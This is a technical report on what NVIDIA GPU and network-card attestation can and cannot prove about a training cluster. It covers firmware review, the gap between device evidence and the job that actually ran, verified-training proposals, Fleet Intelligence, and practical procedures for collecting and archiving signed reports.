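There are good reasons for this arrangement. Only the manufacturer can certify a key while the chip is still in the factory, and it knows best which firmware it released and which bugs that firmware has. Because the manufacturer designed the chip, an operator has to trust it no matter who runs the verifier. Involving other companies would add keys that could be stolen and services that could fail. If an operator is mainly concerned about outside attackers or outdated firmware, its interests also largely match the manufacturer's.

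Attestation provides weaker assurance when the manufacturer itself may not be trustworthy. A government might compel it to sign special firmware for one customer, or an intruder might steal its signing key. NVIDIA could then publish a matching reference value, knowingly or not, and every check would pass. The company also has a commercial reason to present its products as secure, although its reputation would suffer if a false approval became public.

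#### What an independent verifier adds

Companies other than NVIDIA also offer verification services. Intel's service, for example, attests a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together. Customers of these services should ask whether the service checks the GPU evidence itself or forwards it to NVIDIA's NRAS, since forwarding adds little independence from NVIDIA.

An independent verifier can choose its own nonces, keep its own records and enforce a stricter minimum version. It can also detect an error in NRAS. But it still relies on NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values, so it can't recognise harmful firmware that NVIDIA has approved.

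Comparing reference values across customers would help reveal a special release that NVIDIA had approved for only one of them. If NVIDIA had to publish every value in a public log that nobody could edit undetected, anyone could see that such a release existed, but not whether it was harmful.

#### Reviewing the firmware itself

Someone has to read the code to find out whether approved firmware is safe. Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) programme, the manufacturer gives its source code to an approved security company, which reviews it and issues a short signed report. The report contains the hash of the reviewed firmware, so others can tell which release it covers.

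A matching measurement shows that the device reported the manufacturer's firmware and, if that release was reviewed, that outside specialists examined it. Manufacturers can keep their source code private, which makes them more likely to take part in reviews.

Reviewers can still miss vulnerabilities, particularly when the codebase is large and the review budget is fixed. The manufacturer normally pays for the review. A release that fixes an urgent bug may ship before anyone has reviewed it, so an operator who accepted only reviewed firmware might have to stay on a version with a known vulnerability. A better rule would be to accept urgent fixes at once and require a review within a few months.

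The hash in a review helps a verifier only if it corresponds to a value in the device's report, and NVIDIA doesn't publish what each GPU measurement covers or how to calculate it from a firmware file. If NVIDIA agreed, a reviewer with access to the source code could publish this information along with the hash. Operators could then match a GPU's signed report to the code the reviewer read.

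## Does firmware evidence show what computation ran?

Suppose a GPU is in the right server, runs firmware that outside specialists have reviewed, and signs a fresh report. Its owner says it spent the past month training a particular model with particular code and data. The report supports the statements about the GPU and its firmware, but it measures none of the several layers of software and data between that firmware and the finished model.

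### From the device to the model

A training job starts on the host. A script calls a library such as PyTorch, which in turn uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs. CUDA selects the GPU programs that do the arithmetic. (Programmers call these "kernels", but they have nothing to do with the operating system's kernel.) NVIDIA's kernel driver then passes programs, data and commands to the GPU. "This code trained this model on this data" is true only if every link holds:

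| Link | What has to be true | Does the GPU's report cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | A genuine NVIDIA GPU signed the report | Yes |
| Device firmware | The VBIOS is an approved release | Yes |
| Driver-loaded firmware | The firmware that the driver sent is an approved release | Yes |
| Kernel driver | The driver passes on the job's commands and data unchanged | No |
| User libraries | PyTorch, CUDA and the rest are the versions the owner names | No |
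| GPU programs | The GPU ran the programs that the training code calls for | No |
| Data | The GPU received the stated dataset | No |
| Output | The model file came from this run | No |

No claim in the current version of NVIDIA's claims list identifies a program, a dataset or an output. The list has 31 entries for each GPU, covering certificates, signatures, the nonce, firmware versions, the hardware model, secure boot and debugging. One optional claim lists the GPU's connections to NVSwitch chips.

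Firmware evidence does not cover GPU programs, which is surprising because they run on the GPU itself. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at NVIDIA, explains how they get there. The application on the host contains compiled copies of the programs. At launch, CUDA's runtime library picks the copy that suits the GPU, transfers it to GPU memory and has the driver start it. The runtime never checks that this is the intended program.

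### The modified driver that passed

The clearest evidence of the gap is the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, in which a developer's modified kernel driver passed attestation. The "driver" reference values cover only firmware that the driver loads. The developer, who was studying confidential computing on Hopper GPUs, had assumed they were hashes of NVIDIA's kernel modules, the files that make up the driver on the host. The reply confirmed that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

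This was one informal test, and the post doesn't describe what the developer changed in the module. But it's enough to show that the check can pass when the module has been altered.

An altered driver could change what the GPU computes without changing the firmware. Ivanov and colleagues, who built the timing-based check for the A100, write that an attacker who controls the host can change the address of the GPU program to run, the parameters it receives, and the data in the transfer buffers.

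An attacker can change what a GPU computes without writing a malicious program. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe a robot whose software includes several genuine vision models. The attacker swaps the obstacle detector for another of these models that reports "no obstacle" on most inputs. Every program has an approved hash, so checking hashes against an approved list doesn't reveal the swap. The attacker could also keep the same program but launch it with a different number of threads, which can change how many times a loop runs or which part of memory a thread reads.

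Lindenmeier and colleagues detect both attacks by recording each launch and comparing it with a list of the programs and settings allowed at that point in the application. They tested this on a small NVIDIA board for robots. Their method assumes that the operating system, driver and CUDA runtime are uncompromised, so it protects against a flaw in the application but not against a dishonest server owner.

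### What is lost with confidential computing off

The host reaches a GPU's registers and memory through Base Address Registers (BARs), which make parts of the GPU appear as addresses that the host can read and write. According to Gu and colleagues, an administrator on the host can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory this way when CC mode is off. An administrator could therefore copy a model's weights out of the GPU, or overwrite some of them during training, without changing the firmware measurements.

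Gu and colleagues tested how much CC mode hides. They wrote a program that read the whole of BAR0, the 16-megabyte window containing the H100's control registers, four bytes at a time. That took about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

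Roughly 333,000 fields returned a value with confidential computing mode off, compared with 1,042 with it on. The mode evidently hides nearly all of the registers that the host could otherwise read.

The scan doesn't show how much harm the host could do with the registers. It tested reading but not writing, and NVIDIA doesn't document what most of the registers control. Some of the 333,000 fields may be harmless, and some of the 1,042 may be sensitive. A zero could mean that the register is blocked, doesn't exist, or contains zero. Gu and colleagues say in their account of the design that the host can write to registers with CC mode off, and an ordinary driver could hardly operate the GPU otherwise. The figures are for the H100 and could differ for a Blackwell GPU.

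CC mode also authenticates commands. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret through SPDM and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can use these keys to check that a command came from the protected virtual machine, and to decrypt programs and data into protected memory. Counters prevent the host from replaying old encrypted messages. The mode can also encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs in a server, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

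With CC mode off, the job and the GPU share no such keys, so the GPU cannot distinguish the job's commands from commands that someone inserted on the host. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) adds that a dishonest hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can leak data as it moves between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA describes Corelib as opening secure SPDM sessions with the GPU's firmware outside CC mode. But Corelib's purpose is to collect evidence, and nothing in NVIDIA's description suggests that a training job's commands travel through those sessions.

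CC mode also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that it encrypts the contents of commands to the GSP, the GPU's main control processor, but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. A host might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the pointers that mark the next command. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA.

### Two jobs, one report

The measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the driver-loaded firmware, none of which changes when a different program starts. Suppose a server's owner says its GPUs trained a weather model, and an auditor suspects that they trained a language model. Both jobs would use the same GPUs, firmware and settings, so the GPUs would produce the same measurements in either case, or if they had been idle all month.

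Bayes' rule gives the consequence:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the report is under each explanation:

P(report | weather model) ÷ P(report | language model) = 1

If the auditor thought the weather model was three times as likely as the language model before reading the report, the odds are still 3 to 1 afterwards. Collecting a thousand reports doesn't change the odds either, because each report multiplies them by 1.

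An attestation report can help distinguish two jobs if they need different hardware, firmware or settings. For example, if a language model's code required a newer driver than the one in the report, the report would be evidence that the model didn't run. But many jobs run on any recent GPU and driver, so such differences will seldom settle a dispute.

If the owner used a hash of the training code as the nonce, anyone could verify the GPU's signature, but it would show only that somebody had the hash at the time. The GPU treats the nonce as an arbitrary 32-byte value and would sign it even while idle. The context field in newer versions of SPDM has the same limit when a requester fills it with a job number.

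### The report as support for other evidence

The likelihood argument applies to the report alone, but an auditor would rarely have only the report. The owner might also provide the host's log of the code and data used. That log could be misleading if someone tampered with the host, or if altered GPU firmware changed the calculation after the host sent it. A good report makes altered firmware less likely, which makes the log more credible. This is a good reason to collect reports, but how much they help depends on how likely it is that someone tampered with the host.

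Take some invented numbers. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the host and a 2 per cent chance that someone has altered the device's firmware. The two risks are independent. Attestation detects 95 per cent of altered devices and never rejects a healthy one. Before the check, the chance that at least one of the two is compromised is

1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%

If the device passes, the chance that its firmware is altered falls to

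(0.02 × 0.05) ÷ (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 0.1%

and the combined risk becomes

1 − 0.90 × 0.999 ≈ 10.1%

The check has cut the device risk to about a twentieth, but the combined risk has barely moved because most of it came from the host. The result is very different on a well-protected host:

| Host risk | Combined risk before the check | Combined risk after a pass | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
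| 10% | 11.8% | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 90% |

The assumption of independence overstates the benefit of device attestation, because someone who has broken into a host is well placed to attack its devices too. Some of the altered devices will therefore be in servers whose logs were already unreliable, and a clean device report adds little assurance about those servers. A dishonest host might also be able to pass the check every time, for instance by relaying the request to a healthy GPU. In the 10 per cent case, that would leave the combined risk at 10.3 per cent instead of 10.1. The difference is small because a relay defeats the check only where the host is already compromised.

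Even if both risks were zero, the log would be the only evidence of what ran, and the attestation report would remove just one reason to doubt the log.

### What would tie a report to a job

Several additions could supply the missing links:

| Addition | Links it supplies | Main requirement | Possible with CC mode off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured software on the host | Kernel driver and user libraries | Reference values for the host's software | Yes |
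| A measured confidential virtual machine | Driver, code, data and output | A suitable processor and a reviewed virtual machine | No |
| An accelerator that measures its own job | The compiled job | New hardware features | Not on current NVIDIA GPUs |
| Recomputing parts of the run | Code, data and output, but not the GPU | Checkpoints and nearly reproducible arithmetic | Yes |
| Firmware that records model weights | The GPU and the model in its memory | New firmware and a record of the training | In principle |

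#### Measuring the host

The developer with the modified module suggested two Linux features, IMA and dm-verity. IMA hashes files as the system opens them and can record the hashes in the TPM. An auditor who receives the TPM's signed registers and the accompanying log can then check which driver module the host loaded. dm-verity checks each block it reads from a disk against a tree of known hashes and rejects altered blocks.

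The auditor then needs reference values for the host's software, and the owner will probably have to produce many of them. The table of TPM measurements in NVIDIA's attestation guide for network products gives a reference value for the start-up firmware in PCR0 but none for the boot loaders in PCR4.

File hashes can also miss code that runs. An administrator might change the driver in memory after Linux has measured the file. Some GPU programs never exist as finished files, because the host compiles them at launch. On NVIDIA GPUs, a program can also run from memory allocated for data (Lindenmeier et al.), so even a complete list of program files may not include everything that ran.

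#### A confidential virtual machine

The most complete working chain for NVIDIA hardware uses CC mode. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built it with an Intel processor that supports TDX and an H100. A training job proceeds as follows:

1. The processor's TDX software measures a virtual machine as it starts.
2. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation and opens an SPDM session with it. Later traffic uses keys from that session, so the host can't quietly substitute another GPU.
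3. The virtual machine hashes the model's architecture, the training settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into units) and the dataset.
4. It trains the model and hashes the result.
5. It places these hashes and the verifier's challenge in a field of the processor's report. The signature on the report covers both this field and the measurement of the virtual machine.

The field in step 5 resembles a nonce containing a job's hash, but the same signed report also identifies the virtual machine software that filled it in. If a verifier has reviewed that software and knows that it hashes only what it uses, the hashes are evidence about the job. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes the same combination on AMD processors, where a report binds the measurement of the loaded software to data that the virtual machine supplies.

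The dataset may be too large for protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the host controls. Training reads it in random order, and an ordinary running hash would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead convert each record, together with its index, to a number and multiply the numbers in a finite field. The product is the same in any order, and including the index makes it possible to detect a record that the host has moved.

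Hashing each record as it is read can be slow. Calculating statistics for a collection of books took 577 minutes with this method and 332 minutes without it, an increase of 74 per cent. (Chantasantitam and colleagues give 42.5 per cent because they divide by the longer time.) When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing took three seconds of a 339-minute job. Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads below 11 per cent for common operations. Their training test used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a very small model by current standards.

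Their design excludes physical attacks, such as swapping GPUs or tapping the memory bus. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access.

A hash also identifies a file without describing its contents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers certificates stating that a model came from specific code and data, and warns that the owner may have disguised the weights or data. These certificates also don't cover jobs that the owner runs elsewhere. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that this kind of software can verify how someone used the hardware but can't prevent other uses.

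#### An accelerator that measures its own job

A chip could also include the job in its own report. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, built a prototype of this for Graphcore's AI accelerator. A compiler turns the whole training job into binaries and a manifest, which contains the information needed to run them. A security chip on the board measures the manifest and signs the measurement along with the accelerator's configuration. Every party can compile the same source code and check that the manifest matches.

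This suits Graphcore's chip because the compiler fixes every calculation and data transfer in advance. Vaswani and colleagues observe that on a GPU the host's software remains in full control while the job runs, so one hash at the start would provide less evidence of what ran. The prototype needed a new operating mode and encryption circuits, which took up less than 1 per cent of the chip and slowed training by less than 5 per cent. An update couldn't add such circuits to an existing GPU.

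#### Recomputing parts of the run

An auditor can avoid trusting the host's log by repeating some of the computation. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer regularly saves the model's state and publishes a hash that commits to these checkpoints. The auditor then picks random segments, reruns each from its saved state and checks whether the result is nearly the same. The trainer must not be able to predict the segments before committing to the whole run. The minimum chance of catching a fabricated segment follows the same formula as for randomly timed firmware checks. Ten checks have about an 89 per cent chance of catching a trainer who fabricated 20 per cent of the run, but less than a 10 per cent chance if the trainer fabricated only 1 per cent.

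Nguyen and colleagues tested models with at most 500,000 parameters. Verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because their verifier also trains a reference model for a separate statistical check. The recomputation itself took under 1.5 seconds per submission.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a larger-scale system that keeps a signed record of every update to the model and replays a random selection. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. The fast version relies on a strong assumption, that the trainer cannot forge or alter a deliberately obscured program running on a machine the trainer controls.

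Honest recomputation doesn't always give identical numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With about 16 digits of precision, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. Different GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that small differences can accumulate over a training run. A verifier can allow a tolerance, as Nguyen and colleagues do, or require software that fixes the order, such as the library in *Verde* (2025).

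A successful recomputation supports the claim that this code and data produce this model. It doesn't identify the GPUs that did the original work or show what else they did.

#### Firmware that records the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes firmware that would record evidence of the job itself. At random moments, it would pause the job, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory to storage, and log a hash of it. The owner would later have to produce a training record and show, partly by recomputation, that it leads to the hashed weights. A weather model and a language model would leave different hashes, so the likelihood ratio would no longer be 1. Attestation would matter because the owner could otherwise run firmware that logs nothing.

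The manufacturer would have to write firmware that does the logging, refuse to sign versions without it, and block downgrades to older versions. Shavit doesn't expect attestation alone to stop a well-resourced owner with physical access, so the plan also includes inspecting randomly chosen chips.

One of Shavit's examples is a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. Suppose the owner has 100,000 chips and each logs a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that a chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot in a given 30 days is

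1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%

A randomly chosen chip therefore has a chance of 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3 per cent, of holding evidence of the run. To find at least one such chip with 90 per cent probability, inspectors would need

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.003) ≈ 770

inspections over the year. A run ten times as large on the same stock of chips would need only about a tenth as many.

The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone finds a way. The evidence would then cover only the chips the owner had agreed to have monitored.

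## What is the evidence useful for in a training cluster?

An operator can use a device report to find cards that need attention, though the report can't show what the cluster trained. Most of the problems it reveals are probably ordinary, such as a missed update or a card that a technician put back in the wrong server.

| Problem | How it appears in the evidence | What the operator has to supply |
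|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card | The certificate chain doesn't lead to the manufacturer's root | The root certificate |
| Genuine card in the wrong place | A valid report with an unexpected identifier | A list of expected devices |
| Outdated or vulnerable firmware | A release or security version below the minimum | The minimum |
| Unapproved configuration | A configuration value that differs from the reference value | A saved value, where the manufacturer publishes none |
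| Debugging left on | The token status on a ConnectX-8, or the dbgstat claim for a GPU | A record of authorised debugging |
| Inconsistent versions | Different values from devices of the same model | Reports from the whole fleet |

An operator can look for inconsistent versions even though NVIDIA doesn't explain its GPU measurements. If 7,990 of 8,000 identical GPUs return the same value at some index and ten return another, those ten are worth investigating. Some of the differences may have a harmless cause, such as a memory repair.

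### How common are firmware flaws and attacks?

Vulnerable firmware is common enough to plan for. Even the DGX B300 release that fixed the 60-day hang had known vulnerabilities.

Known cases of malicious firmware are much rarer. In 2010, Loïc Duflot and colleagues at the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, showed in the laboratory that an attacker could take over a Broadcom network card by sending packets to a flawed remote-management feature in its firmware.

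The best-known real attacks involve components other than GPUs and network cards. Kaspersky reported in 2015 that a group it called Equation could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from many manufacturers, but had found only a few victims of that tool. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malicious firmware for HPE's iLO management controller. The malware blocked firmware updates while appearing to install them, so an administrator who relied on the reported version would have thought the update had worked.

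There appears to be no public count of such attacks and no confirmed public case of malicious firmware in a data-centre GPU. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because owners have had few ways to notice one.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

The main deployment of GPU attestation outside CC mode is Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free monitoring service. An agent on each server sends temperatures, errors, utilisation and other data to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. The agent is open source, so customers can inspect what it collects, and read-only, so it doesn't change the server's configuration.

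For attestation, the agent collects signed evidence from each GPU and sends it to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail result to Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA runs this check daily or when the customer asks.

NVIDIA says the check shows that a GPU's configuration is untampered with and "up to date", but old firmware can match the reference values for its own release. A separate vulnerability report partly addresses this by listing known flaws in GPU drivers and VBIOS releases, the number of affected machines and the version that fixes each flaw. NVIDIA builds this list from the versions that machines report, so altered firmware could avoid being listed by reporting a false version, and an operator should therefore read the vulnerability report together with the result of the check.

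Programs that use the results also need some maintenance. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, version 1.9 renamed the "integrityCheck" field to "verificationCheck", along with the fields for the reason and the time of the last check. The old names still work in version 1 of the interface, but NVIDIA has deprecated them. A script should read the time as well as the result, because a GPU that passed last week may have stopped answering since.

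#### From an option to a requirement

When NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service is no longer optional for some customers. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the US.

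The requirement is meant to combat smuggling. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg, which described the change as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

Detecting smuggled GPUs is harder than the service's original job of helping companies monitor their own. A company has no reason to deceive itself, whereas a smuggler would control the server on which the agent runs. The smuggler still couldn't forge a GPU's signature. But the signed measurements don't include location, so that has to come from other data, and a server at the approved site could relay requests to a GPU moved abroad. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

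NVIDIA trusts the host less in NICo, its software for managing bare-metal servers. Its principles for NICo include "The machine is untrustworthy" and a requirement that all monitoring bypass the machine's own operating system. Fleet Intelligence has moved some way toward this, since its vulnerability report also accepts data from an out-of-band collector.

#### What users have said

NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It may attest fewer, because it monitors Hopper GPUs without attesting them.

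There is little independent opinion on Fleet Intelligence. Chuan Li, chief scientific officer of the cloud company Lambda, praised its alerts and reports in a statement that NVIDIA published, but Lambda was an early-access customer and the statement doesn't mention attestation. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a company with customers in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US export rules would slow honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region", but would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. No independent technical test of the service appears to be public, so its error rate and resistance to a dishonest owner are unknown.

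### Collecting evidence around a job

A daily pass or fail result is enough for routine maintenance. An operator who may have to answer questions about a particular training run also needs the signed reports and a way to link them to that run. According to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, installing the Fleet Intelligence agent also installs nvattest and Corelib, so the server has the tools to collect GPU reports separately.

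Suppose an outside auditor wants evidence about one job on the DGX B300 with its eight GPUs and eight ConnectX-8 cards. The operator and the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. The operator writes a job record. This file contains the job's number, hashes of its code, settings and dataset, the identifiers of the sixteen devices, and 32 random bytes.
2. The auditor sends a challenge of 32 random bytes.
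3. The operator combines the challenge with a hash of the job record to make the nonce.
4. Once the driver has loaded the GPUs' firmware, Corelib collects eight reports with this nonce. The BMC collects eight more from the network cards, if it supports the request that NVIDIA documents for BlueField.
5. The operator sends all sixteen reports and the hash of the record to the auditor, who notes the time. If the reports pass, the scheduler starts the job.
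6. When the job ends, the operator writes a closing record with hashes of the opening record, the opening reports and the finished model. The auditor sends a new challenge, and the two of them repeat steps 3 to 5 before anyone resets a device.

The operator has to collect the closing reports before a reset, which probably clears a ConnectX-8's record of debug tokens that someone has used and removed. If the job's checkpoints matter, the operator should also collect reports from the devices that handle storage traffic.

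#### Making the nonce

With R for the job record, C for the auditor's challenge and H for the hash function SHA-256, the nonce is

N = H(C ‖ H(R))

SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, exactly the length of an SPDM nonce. On Linux, with the challenge in CHALLENGE as 64 hexadecimal digits, two lines are enough:

```
RECORD=$(sha256sum job.json | cut -d' ' -f1)
NONCE=$(printf '%s%s' "$CHALLENGE" "$RECORD" | sha256sum | cut -d' ' -f1)
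```

The first line hashes the record. The second joins the challenge and that hash as text, then hashes the result to produce the 64 digits that nvattest requires.

The auditor can recompute N from C and H(R) without reading the record, so the operator can keep the record confidential unless a dispute arises. The 32 random bytes in the record prevent the auditor from discovering its contents by testing guesses against the hash.

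#### What the nonce establishes

The auditor's challenge, one half of the nonce N, shows when the devices signed. If the auditor sends it at 09:00:00 and receives the reports at 09:00:20, the devices signed within those 20 seconds. The other half, the record's hash H(R), shows that the record existed before the devices signed, because nobody could compute N without it. The operator therefore can't replace the record six months later with one that names a different dataset.

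The auditor needs both the challenge and the record. Without the challenge, the operator could write a record in January, collect good reports, and present them in March as evidence about a job that was just starting. The record adds the operator's commitment about the job, which the sixteen recent reports would not contain on their own.

The nonce doesn't show that the devices ran the job, since an idle GPU would sign it too. The record could also be false from the start. Likewise, the closing nonce shows that the finished model existed before the closing signatures, but someone could have trained it elsewhere.

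Two reports do not cover the time between them. The operator can add checks at random moments during the run, which should be practical because Fleet Intelligence collects evidence from working servers every day.

### What to keep

A verifier's "pass" is hard to re-examine later. The signed bytes are not, provided that the operator also keeps everything needed to check them:

| Item | Why a later check needs it |
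|---|---|
| The SPDM request and response from each device | The device's signature covers these exact bytes |
| Certificate chains | A firmware update can change the device's signing key |
| Reference values, with their signatures | The manufacturer may withdraw or replace them |
| Revocation responses, with dates | They show whether a certificate was valid at the time |
| Challenges, job records and times of receipt | They link the reports to the job |
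| The verifier's result, version and policy | They explain why the operator accepted the device |

Anyone using another company's verifier still needs to store NVIDIA's files. Even Intel's local verifier gets its reference values from NVIDIA's service, so it couldn't repeat a check on an old release if NVIDIA had stopped providing the values for that release.

An operator can feed saved files back into NVIDIA's tool, nvattest. In a 2025 edition of its manual, NVIDIA lists options for applying a policy file and for fetching reference values and revocation status from addresses the operator chooses, which could point to an archive. For network cards, NVIDIA's format allows both signed and unsigned reference files. The operator should keep the signed version, because an auditor cannot tell whether someone has edited an unsigned one.

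Storage is no obstacle. If a B300's report is about the size of the H100's, and a ConnectX-8's about the size of the ConnectX-9's, the reports before and after one job take

2 × (8 × 3.7 + 8 × 1.3) = 80 kilobytes

per server, or 80 megabytes for a job on 1,000 servers, before certificates and reference files. Fleet Intelligence is no substitute for this archive. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, and questions about a model could arise long after that.

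### When a device fails

When a verifier can't confirm that a system is in a good state, *RFC 9334* suggests reducing the system's access, taking it out of service, or flagging it for repair. The right response depends on the failure and on whether a job is running.

| Result | First step | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature or wrong nonce | Repeat with a new nonce | Remove the server and check the software that carries the messages |
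| Unexpected identifier | Check the maintenance records | Inspect the slot |
| Measurement mismatch | Save the report, then look for a known cause | Reinstall the firmware or replace the device |
| No reference values for this release | Ask the manufacturer for them | Return to a release that has them |
| Debug token | Look for an authorised repair | Treat the device as tampered with |
| No answer from a device that answered before | Try another channel, such as the BMC | Treat it as a failed check |

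Saving the failed report comes first because the usual remedies destroy evidence. The H100 that failed at index 9 passed after a complete stop and restart, and whatever had caused the mismatch was gone. An operator who has saved the report can at least compare it with later ones.

A device that does not respond to an attestation request should normally fail the check. Otherwise, a host with tampered firmware could discard the bad reports. But some devices, such as the ConnectX-6, have never been able to respond, and failing every one of them would teach staff to ignore the alarms. The operator can instead mark such devices "not attested" in the inventory and decide which jobs may use them.

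#### During a run

Holding back a doubtful server before a job starts causes little disruption, but stopping a running job causes much more. For example, a job on 128 of these servers would use 2,048 GPUs and network cards in total. If one device in 1,000 failed its daily check for a harmless reason, the operator would see about two false alarms a day, and stopping the job each time would make a long run impossible.

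A better default is to let the job continue to its next checkpoint, then move the work to a spare server and investigate the failed device. Signs of tampering, such as an unexplained debug token, justify stopping the job immediately.

The operator then has to decide how much of the training to discard. Servers combine their gradients, so one altered card could have affected the whole model at any time since its last good report. Returning to a checkpoint from the time of that report loses up to a day of training if cards are checked daily, or about four hours if they are checked at each four-hourly checkpoint. If the mismatch has a known harmless cause, the operator has no reason to discard anything.

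#### Resets and updates

A reset or firmware update divides a run into segments, because the device may load different firmware when it restarts. The operator should log the time and reason, wait until the driver has reloaded the GPU's firmware, and collect a new report before the job resumes. If a crash prevented the operator from collecting a closing report for the earlier segment, the operator should record that gap in the log.

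The reports alone won't reveal an unlogged reset. An H100 derives the same attestation key at each reset if the measured values haven't changed, so its reports from before and after differ only in the nonces, the device's random numbers, and the signature. An auditor has to rely on the host's or the BMC's log to detect resets.

Planned updates can usually wait until the job ends. If one can't, for example because attackers are exploiting the flaw it fixes, the operator needs the archive to include reference values for both the old and new releases.

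### Passing the results to an outsider

The formats for sharing results differ mainly in whose signature the recipient can check:

| Format | Who signs it | Can the recipient check the device's signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence from nvattest or Redfish | The device | Yes |
| Result token from NRAS or another verifier | The verifier | No |
| Fleet Intelligence inventory report | NVIDIA | No |
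| IETF Device Assignment Token | The software that assembles it | Only if the token includes it |

A Fleet Intelligence inventory report is the easiest evidence to hand over. It comes as a spreadsheet file with a separate signature, which anyone can check with NVIDIA's public key and the open-source program cosign. "Verified OK" means that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. The recipient can't use the report to repeat NVIDIA's check of the GPUs.

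NVIDIA provides only its latest public key, and expects to change keys only after a compromise. If a report's signature check fails after such a change, the recipient should ask the customer to download the report again with a new signature. That may not work once the data behind the report has passed its retention period. Saving the old key wouldn't fully solve the problem, because whoever stole the private key could sign a false report and backdate it. NVIDIA doesn't publish these signatures in a public log that might expose the forgery. An auditor should therefore keep a dated copy of each report when it arrives.

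#### The IETF draft

A common format would let an auditor handle devices from several manufacturers with one program. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes one called the Device Assignment Token. It contains a nonce and an entry for each device. Each entry has a name such as "spdm:ACME:WIDGET:0123456789" and can contain the device's measurements, its certificates or both.

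The measurement signature is optional. When present, it comes with the two nonces, the certificate slot, the hash algorithm and the transcript that the device signed, so a third party can check it. The draft's example omits the signature. The draft also allows the software that collects the evidence to check each device itself and pass on only its findings. Poirier and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient may not always be able to tell whether it has received evidence or findings.

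That flexibility makes sense for confidential virtual machines, which the draft was written for. Protected software in those machines assembles and signs the token, and the recipient can verify that software through the processor's attestation. With CC mode off, ordinary host software would sign the token, and whoever controls the host could make it sign anything. An auditor who accepts these tokens from such a server should insist on the optional device signatures.

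NVIDIA's current devices don't quite fit the format either, because they use SPDM 1.1 and the draft follows SPDM 1.3. In version 1.3, the signed data includes a 100-byte prefix and the earlier negotiation. Version 1.1 signatures cover neither, but the draft requires the prefix in every signature entry, so someone would have to define an exception for version 1.1. The draft also allows nonces of up to 64 bytes, so an auditor who wants to find the same value in the devices' own signatures should choose a 32-byte nonce.

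For a PCIe device without SPDM, the token can include an entry with the vendor and model numbers from the device's configuration space. This lets an operator list every card in a mixed cluster, but the device signs nothing, so the entry is only the host's description of the device.

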